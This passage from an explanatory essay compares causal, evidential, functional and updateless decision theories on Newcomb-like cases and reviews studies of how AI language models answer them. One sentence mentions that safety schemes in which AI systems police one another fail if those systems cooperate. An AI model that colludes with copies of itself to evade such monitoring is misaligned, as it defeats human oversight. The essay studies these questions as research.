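where V(*x*) is the value of outcome *x*, the sum runs over all outcomes, and *d* □→ *x* means "if I did *d*, *x* would result". Stalnaker interpreted these probabilities causally, so the player takes both boxes for the usual reason.

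In 1981, Terence Horgan kept the formula but read the conditionals as backtracking ones. A backtracking conditional lets earlier events differ to fit the supposed act, as in "if I took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it." With a 99% reliable predictor, the player is 99% confident that taking one box would bring her the million. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Horgan later described the dispute over which reading should guide choice as a stalemate.

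An isolated copy is a harder case for the backtracker than a predictor is. In Newcomb's problem, a single change in the player's earlier character could change both the act and the forecast. Now suppose A gives and asks what would have happened if it had kept. If A and B arose independently, a change in A's past would leave B as it was, so B would keep as well only if something in B's past changed separately.

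A can avoid this result by reading the conditional so that the match between the copies stays fixed, even though this requires two changes. Giving then scores 2 and keeping scores 0. But the usual reason for backtracking, that a different act would have had a different history, does not require keeping the match fixed.

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. One of his reasons is that in a deterministic world the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently, although she can't cause that difference. His formula doesn't require taking one box, although this reason might suggest that he would. According to Gallow, Hedden's preferred theory is the one that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed. On the usual reading of its conditionals, an agent who follows it takes both boxes, and keeps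 the unit when B is an independent copy. She would do otherwise only if the conditionals were read in a way like Horgan's.

### Choosing a disposition or a policy

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that agents should judge their dispositions by how well off those dispositions make them, and that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. He recommended being a "constrained maximiser", someone who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too. This disposition benefits her because others can at least partly see it and will cooperate in return. A disposition to take one box likewise benefits an agent if the predictor can detect it.

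An isolated B can't see A's disposition, so A gains nothing from B by becoming a constrained maximiser. But A may be unable to restrict the disposition to partners who can detect it. In the earlier example of a partner who scans A with 90% accuracy, being disposed to give raised A's expected payoff by 1.4. An unrestricted disposition is therefore still worth having if A plays fewer than 1.4 games with isolated partners for each game with a partner who scans it. A will then give to its isolated copy, and Gauthier would call the act rational, although the benefits that justify it come from other partners.

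Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive choice in 2010, in a discussion of agents who would do better if they could bind themselves. A cohesive agent considers complete plans, which assign an act to every situation it might face, and follows the plan that looks best by its initial beliefs. Unlike a resolute chooser, it need not have adopted the plan earlier. One can score the plans causally or evidentially, and the causal version has the same structure as updateless CDT.

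An updateless causal reasoner takes one box if the predictor has examined it, because its policy helps to cause the predictor's forecast. Its policy does not help to cause the act of an independent copy, so it refuses to cooperate with the copy, even if it is more confident that the copy will match its choice than that the predictor is right.

This verdict depends on B's history. If someone made B by copying A, A's original policy helped cause B's, so an updateless causal reasoner gives. If a programmer made both agents from one template, changing the template would change both agents' acts, but A chooses only its own policy, which doesn't affect B's.

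If an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) rewrites its own decision procedure, its successor will ignore predictions based on the agent as it was before the rewrite. An agent using an updateless version of CDT also takes those predictions into account, as long as its policy helped cause them.

| Theory | What it changes | Newcomb's problem | Isolated, independent exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
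| Spohn | The decision can cause both the act and the forecast | One box, if the commitment came before the forecast | Keep |
| Poellinger | Adds non-causal links that interventions don't cut | One box | Give |
| *ACDT* | Learns which extra arrows to draw | One box, after enough experience | Give only if it extends what it learned to links it can't test |
| Horgan | Lets the past vary with the act | One box | Give only if the match between copies stays fixed |
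| Hedden | Separates counterfactual dependence from causation | Both boxes, on the usual reading | Keep |
| Gauthier | Evaluates dispositions | One box, if the predictor can detect the disposition | Give only if a disposition that pays elsewhere also covers B |
| Causal cohesive choice, updateless CDT | Evaluates plans or policies | One box, if the policy affects the forecast | Keep |

### Causal in name only?

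A critic may say that a theory is no longer causal if it recommends giving to an isolated copy in order to gain from the copy's gift. A can expect more from B by giving only if A treats B's act as varying with something about A that has no influence on B, which CDT forbids. Choosing a policy or a disposition instead of an act doesn't help, because those don't affect an independent copy either. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor has usually learned something about the player, so a causal theory can still recommend taking one box.

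Spohn replies that the border between causal and evidential theories is unclear, and that taking both boxes can't be what defines CDT, since Eells also recommended it from an evidential theory. Every arrow in Spohn's full graph is an ordinary causal one, and he ignores correlations that don't come from the decision itself. Poellinger suspects that Spohn's agent is still reasoning evidentially, because she seems only to observe which values follow from which. If Spohn's reply succeeds, it is because he requires a causal path from the decision, and because of that same requirement his theory recommends keeping when B is an independent copy.

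Poellinger's own theory is more vulnerable to the objection. He treats causal relations as a way of organising knowledge, and he grants that some of his graph's implications about influence across time would not survive physical scrutiny. Someone who shares this view of causation can call the theory causal. But the contour between two copies plays the same role as the logical arrow in functional decision theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of that theory, distinguishes this kind of dependence from physical causation.

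Armstrong argues in defence that people learned what causes what from experience, and suggests that we would have a different view of causality if Newcomb problems were common. He adds that drawing new arrows out of a decision is no more arbitrary than cutting the arrows into it. A commenter on *ACDT* would rather accept an acausal decision theory than a different causal structure. Armstrong has a fair point about links that an agent can test by acting, since changing one thing to see whether another changes is a good way to find causes. But this doesn't support drawing an arrow between A and a partner whose response A can never observe.

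A backtracker can point out that nearly all the founders of CDT stated it in terms of counterfactuals, as Gallow shows. Brian Skyrms, the exception, also accepted a counterfactual version, but only with conditionals that hold fixed the factors outside the agent's influence, which backtracking conditionals do not. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, argue that deterministic cases require causal theorists to distinguish the counterfactuals that matter to a choice from those that don't. A causal theorist could therefore agree that, in some sense, B would have kept if A had, and still deny that this is a reason for A to give.

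Whether these theories count as causal matters less than whether they could persuade a causal decision theorist. If she adopted CDT because she thinks acts should be judged by what they bring about, a contour or a backtracking conditional won't change her mind, because to use either she must already accept that B's act can vary with A's. She has more reason to reconsider when B is an exact, deterministic copy of A, because then, as explained earlier, she can't hold fixed everything outside A's influence. If she holds fixed the match between the agents instead of B's act, she gives, and she can say that CDT never settled which of the two to hold fixed. She can't say this when B is a near copy or a fallible forecaster, because she can then hold B's act fixed.

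## Can trading behaviour tell the theories apart?

A's behaviour can distinguish two theories only where they recommend different acts. The table compares five theories in seven cases. In each case A cares only about its own total and, except in the last row, can give up 1 so that B gains 3. An asterisk marks a disputed entry.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
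| An exact copy that arose independently | keep | give | give | give | keep |
| A partner with A's disposition but a different algorithm | keep | give* | keep | give* | keep |
| A near copy | keep | give | keep* | give | keep |
| A coin toss decides that A, not its independent copy, can give, and A has seen the result | keep | keep | give | give | keep |
| The same coin toss, with a partner who scanned A beforehand | keep | keep | give | give | give |
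| A partner who simulates A | give* | give | give | give | give* |
| XOR Blackmail, after the letter arrives | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse | refuse |

If B is an exact but causally independent copy of A, CDT and updateless CDT recommend keeping because neither A's act nor its policy affects B. EDT and updateless EDT recommend giving because A's choice is conclusive evidence of B's. FDT also recommends giving, because both acts are outputs of the same function.

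When A and B share only a disposition that A hasn't discovered, both evidential theories recommend giving, because the act or policy of giving is evidence that both agents are generous. Supporters of the tickle defence dispute both recommendations, since they expect A to notice its generous impulse before it chooses. The other three theories recommend keeping, because no choice A makes, even of its decision function's output, changes B's disposition or act.

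For the near copy, suppose A is 80% confident that B will make the same choice as A. That is enough for both evidential theories to recommend giving, but it doesn't change what either causal theory recommends. FDT recommends keeping if Kollin is right that slightly different algorithms have separate outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea of treating exact copies as fully under one's "logical control". If A also has enough such control over a near copy, FDT recommends giving.

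In the coin-toss deal with an independent copy, only FDT and updateless EDT recommend giving, because they judge the policy "give if able" by its value before the toss and expect the copy's policy to match. If B scanned A before the toss and would have given only to an agent it expected to give, the deal is counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes. An updateless causal reasoner in A's position then also gives, because A's policy helped to cause B's forecast. The other four theories recommend the same acts as before.

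In the simulation case, B copies the choice of a simulation of A, and A can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Both evidential theories recommend giving because A's choice is evidence of what the simulation chooses. FDT also recommends giving, because the original and the simulation run the same decision function. A causal reasoner gives if her credence that she is the simulation is above a quarter. An updateless causal reasoner gives on the same condition, unless she judges her policy as if she were certainly the original. Both causal results depend on contested rules for self-locating belief and on the simulation caring about the original's payoff.

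### XOR Blackmail

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites. She thinks the chance is 1%, and the damage would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the rumour is true and can predict infallibly how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true (a condition called "XOR" in logic): the house has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter. The letter truthfully explains all this. The blackmailer cannot cause or remove termites.

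Her losses depend on how she is disposed to respond:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| **She would refuse** | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

If the letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist pays, because she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays, which would make her sure the house is sound, and $1,000,000 if she refuses, which would make her sure it has termites. A causal decision theorist refuses. She reasons that the termites are already there or they aren't, and that paying costs her another $1,000 either way. A functional decision theorist also refuses, because her decision affects only whether the letter comes, and she would lose $990 more on average if she were disposed to pay.

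Updateless EDT also works by conditioning, but it conditions on a policy, using the beliefs the homeowner had before the letter came. Her policy was then no evidence about termites, since 1% of payers and 1% of refusers have them. The expected losses are those in the table, so she refuses. An updateless causal reasoner uses the same figures, because the homeowner's policy affects the blackmailer's forecast but not the termites.

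Refusing to pay is correlated with having termites only among people who receive the letter, because of how the blackmailer chooses whom to send it to. But A's choice is correlated with its copy's choice before A observes anything. This is why updateless EDT can recommend both giving to a copy and refusing to pay the blackmailer.

The tickle defence doesn't help an evidential decision theorist. Even if she knows all her motives, refusing after she gets the letter still implies termites. EDT recommends paying even if the blackmailer is fallible. If his forecasts are right 90% of the time, a recipient who pays has about a 0.1% chance of termites, and one who refuses has about 8.3%. A difference of 8.2 percentage points in the chance of losing $1,000,000 is worth far more than the $1,000 payment.

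Each side can claim that its followers do better. Among people who receive a letter from the infallible blackmailer, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. Among all homeowners, refusers lose less on average. An evidential decision theorist who heard of the scheme in advance would accept the second comparison and pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. The case is therefore strongest against someone who thinks that a good theory shouldn't require its followers to bind themselves in this way.

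### What one choice reveals

A's giving to an independent exact copy is evidence against CDT and updateless CDT, but it doesn't favour any one of EDT, FDT and updateless EDT over the other two. Suppose an observer thinks all five theories equally likely. Allowing for mistakes and kindness, she expects an agent to give 90% of the time if its theory recommends giving and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If A gives, the probability that it follows one of the two causal theories falls from 40% to 13%, and the probability of each of the other three rises from 20% to 29%. No number of further trials with independent copies can separate these three.

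Refusal is also weak evidence of an agent's decision theory, because her beliefs or values can explain it. An evidential reasoner refuses if she thinks the shift is only 0.2, or if she has learned her own disposition and no longer regards her choice as evidence. A causal reasoner who might be a simulation refuses if she cares only about her own experiences.

Varying the stakes helps tell the theories apart. Suppose B is a predictor, and an experimenter changes *G*, the size of B's possible gift to A, while leaving A's gift to B at 3. If *s* is the shift, an evidential reasoner gives when *sG* is above 1, so if she starts giving when *G* passes 5, her estimate of *s* is 0.2. A causal reasoner who is certain that she is the original keeps at every value of *G*. A charitable agent's choice doesn't change with *G* either, because it depends on how much B gains.

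Someone who hedges between EDT and CDT, as in the evidentialist's wager, also has a switching point. If her credence in EDT is *c*, she scores giving *csG* − 1 higher than keeping. An agent with *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.4 switches at the same point as a convinced evidentialist with *s* = 0.2. The experimenter can infer only the product of *c* and *s* from these choices, and so needs another way to find out what the agent believes about B. An agent who refuses at every value of *G* may be a causal reasoner, or may follow EDT and think that *s* is zero.

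### The smallest set that separates all five

Two cases with two possible acts each produce at most four patterns of behaviour, so separating five theories takes at least three cases. Three from the table are enough:

| Theory | Independent exact copy | Coin toss, partner scanned A | Shared disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | keep | keep | keep |
| Updateless CDT | keep | give | keep |
| EDT | give | keep | give |
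| FDT | give | give | keep |
| Updateless EDT | give | give | give |

A's choice in the copy case shows whether it acts on connections that are not physically causal. Its choice in the coin-toss case shows whether it sets aside what it has seen. The shared-disposition case shows whether A will trade on evidence alone or needs a partner that runs or models A's own decision function.

Of the three cases, only the shared disposition has disputed entries. Trading behaviour can distinguish FDT from updateless EDT only in that case or in the near copy, which is also disputed. Without those two cases, the five theories fall into four groups, with FDT and updateless EDT together.

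The test also assumes that several things stay the same across the three cases:

- A's values. If A cares about its values everywhere and thinks similar coins land both ways elsewhere, it may follow EDT and still give after the toss.
- B's history. If a causal path runs from A's policy to the copy, an updateless causal reasoner gives to the copy too.
- A's self-knowledge. If A learns its disposition, an evidential decision theorist keeps in the third case and then can't be distinguished from a follower of CDT or FDT by that case alone.
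- A's beliefs about simulation. A causal reasoner may give to a scanner if she suspects that she is the scan.
- A's prior. An updateless agent gives after the coin toss only if its prior made that policy look worthwhile.

An agent might also produce one of these patterns without following any of the theories. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. An agent following this rule gives in all three cases, because "give" comes before "keep", and so looks like a follower of updateless EDT. A generous agent does too. The experimenter can check for both by adding a partner whose choice is unrelated to A's. All five theories then recommend keeping, but these agents would still give. XOR Blackmail is another check, because an agent who hands over money whenever asked will pay and a follower of updateless EDT will not.

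### Asking AI models

Researchers have put questions of this kind to AI systems. MacDermott and colleagues give two reasons why the answers matter. An AI system may actually meet copies and predictors of itself, because people can duplicate or inspect its code. Some safety proposals also rely on several AI systems policing one another, and would fail if the systems cooperated instead.

In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez published a dataset, now known as DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have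 no correct answers. The distinction matters because a model can correctly identify what EDT recommends without recommending the same thing itself.

The 2024 paper found that models were more likely to take one box if they scored higher on the capability questions or on general tests. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recounts this result and repeats the exercise with models from early 2026. Those models took one box, smoked in the smoking lesion problem and gave the thirder's answer about Sleeping Beauty. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* also found that every model it tried took one box. Some gave reasoning like FDT's, while others explicitly preferred EDT.

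A Latvian thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 problems and collected 5,760 responses. On average, 84% of the answers supported EDT over CDT. However, the models scored 93.8% on the questions about EDT and 48.7% on those about CDT. This makes the preference harder to interpret, because a model that can't work out what CDT recommends may go against it by mistake.

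Lack of understanding is a less likely explanation for the newest models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, answers 98% of DTBench's capability questions correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests.

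Even so, a high EDT score doesn't show that a model follows EDT. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, members of the dataset's team explain that EDT and FDT give the same answers to almost all of its questions. A few cases, such as XOR Blackmail and counterfactual mugging, distinguish updateful EDT from updateless theories. The team tentatively plans to add more of these, but thinks it unlikely that the dataset will ever distinguish updateless EDT from FDT, because cases where everyone agrees that the two differ are hard to find.

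One team member reviewed the attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, leaving out 16 that also measured something else. For example, one excluded question asks whether an AI assistant *must* warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave as CDT recommends, and a model can answer "no" without favouring CDT. The team member thought that EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all agree on 13 of the remaining 17 questions. Only two questions separated updateful EDT from the other two theories. So most of the model's departures from EDT were not signs that it followed FDT instead.

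The review also reports Yudkowsky's suggestion for detecting FDT, which is to look for a model that takes one box and smokes. The 2026 models fit this pattern. But evidential theorists who accept Ahmed's version of the tickle defence also recommend both acts, so the pattern counts against ordinary CDT but doesn't distinguish FDT from this form of evidential theory.

All these results report what models say they would do. A model may say it would take one box because it has read many arguments for doing so, and *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. To learn how a model behaves, an experimenter has to give it choices with consequences rather than rely on its description of what it would do.

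### What training rewards

A program can also learn to act as a decision theory recommends without reasoning about it. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its act. One example is a cautious self-driving car. Drivers who know that such cars rarely take risks cut in front of them more often, whatever a particular car does that day.

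They considered learners that estimate the value of each act from experience and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes one box with probability *g*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. On average, taking one box yields 10*g* and taking both yields 10*g* + 5, so taking both is better by 5 at every value of *g*. But the policy yields 5 + 5*g* on average, which is highest when the learner always takes one box.

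Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the learner follows it, no other act would do better than the acts it selects. In this problem the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so the learner ends with 5 when it could have had 10.

The same result applies to a learner that plays the donation game against a copy with the same policy, if each chooses its act by a separate random draw. When both give with probability *g*, giving yields 3*g* − 1 and keeping yields 3*g*, so the learner can settle only on keeping. The policy as a whole yields 2*g*, which is highest when both always give. The learner behaves like a causal reasoner because its random experiments with keeping don't change the copy's behaviour, so it measures only the causal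 effect of its own act.

A different set-up can lead to the opposite behaviour. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. The learner then finds that taking one box is followed by more reward. A learner that stops experimenting early may also stay with one box, because it never discovers what the second box would add. Other learners never settle on any policy. Earlier researchers had shown that learners which assign values to whole policies, instead of single acts, end up with the policy that EDT favours.

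Bell and colleagues proved their results for learners much simpler than a modern language model, which also learns from a great deal of human writing. A language model might therefore defend one-boxing in conversation and still learn to keep its unit in games against its copies.

An agent's behaviour can also reflect the decision theory of whoever rewards it. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and found that they are guided by both their own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to evaluate their acts. Suppose A and B are exact copies, and an overseer who follows EDT sees A's act but not B's. He scores giving at 2 and keeping at 0. If A is a causal reasoner who wants a high score, she gives, because her act causes the score. An observer who didn't know about the overseer would conclude that she wasn't a causal reasoner.

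Copies of a language model present a further difficulty because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two copies given the same prompt have the same probability of giving, but they may still act differently. If a model knows that probability exactly, its own act is no evidence about the other copy's, and EDT recommends keeping. If it thinks every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, it should expect the other copy to give with probability 2/3 if the model itself gives and 1/3 if it keeps. This difference of 1/3 leaves an evidential reasoner indifferent in the donation game. An experimenter who wants to use copies to test for CDT should therefore remove the randomness and tell the model so, or find out how predictable the model thinks it is.
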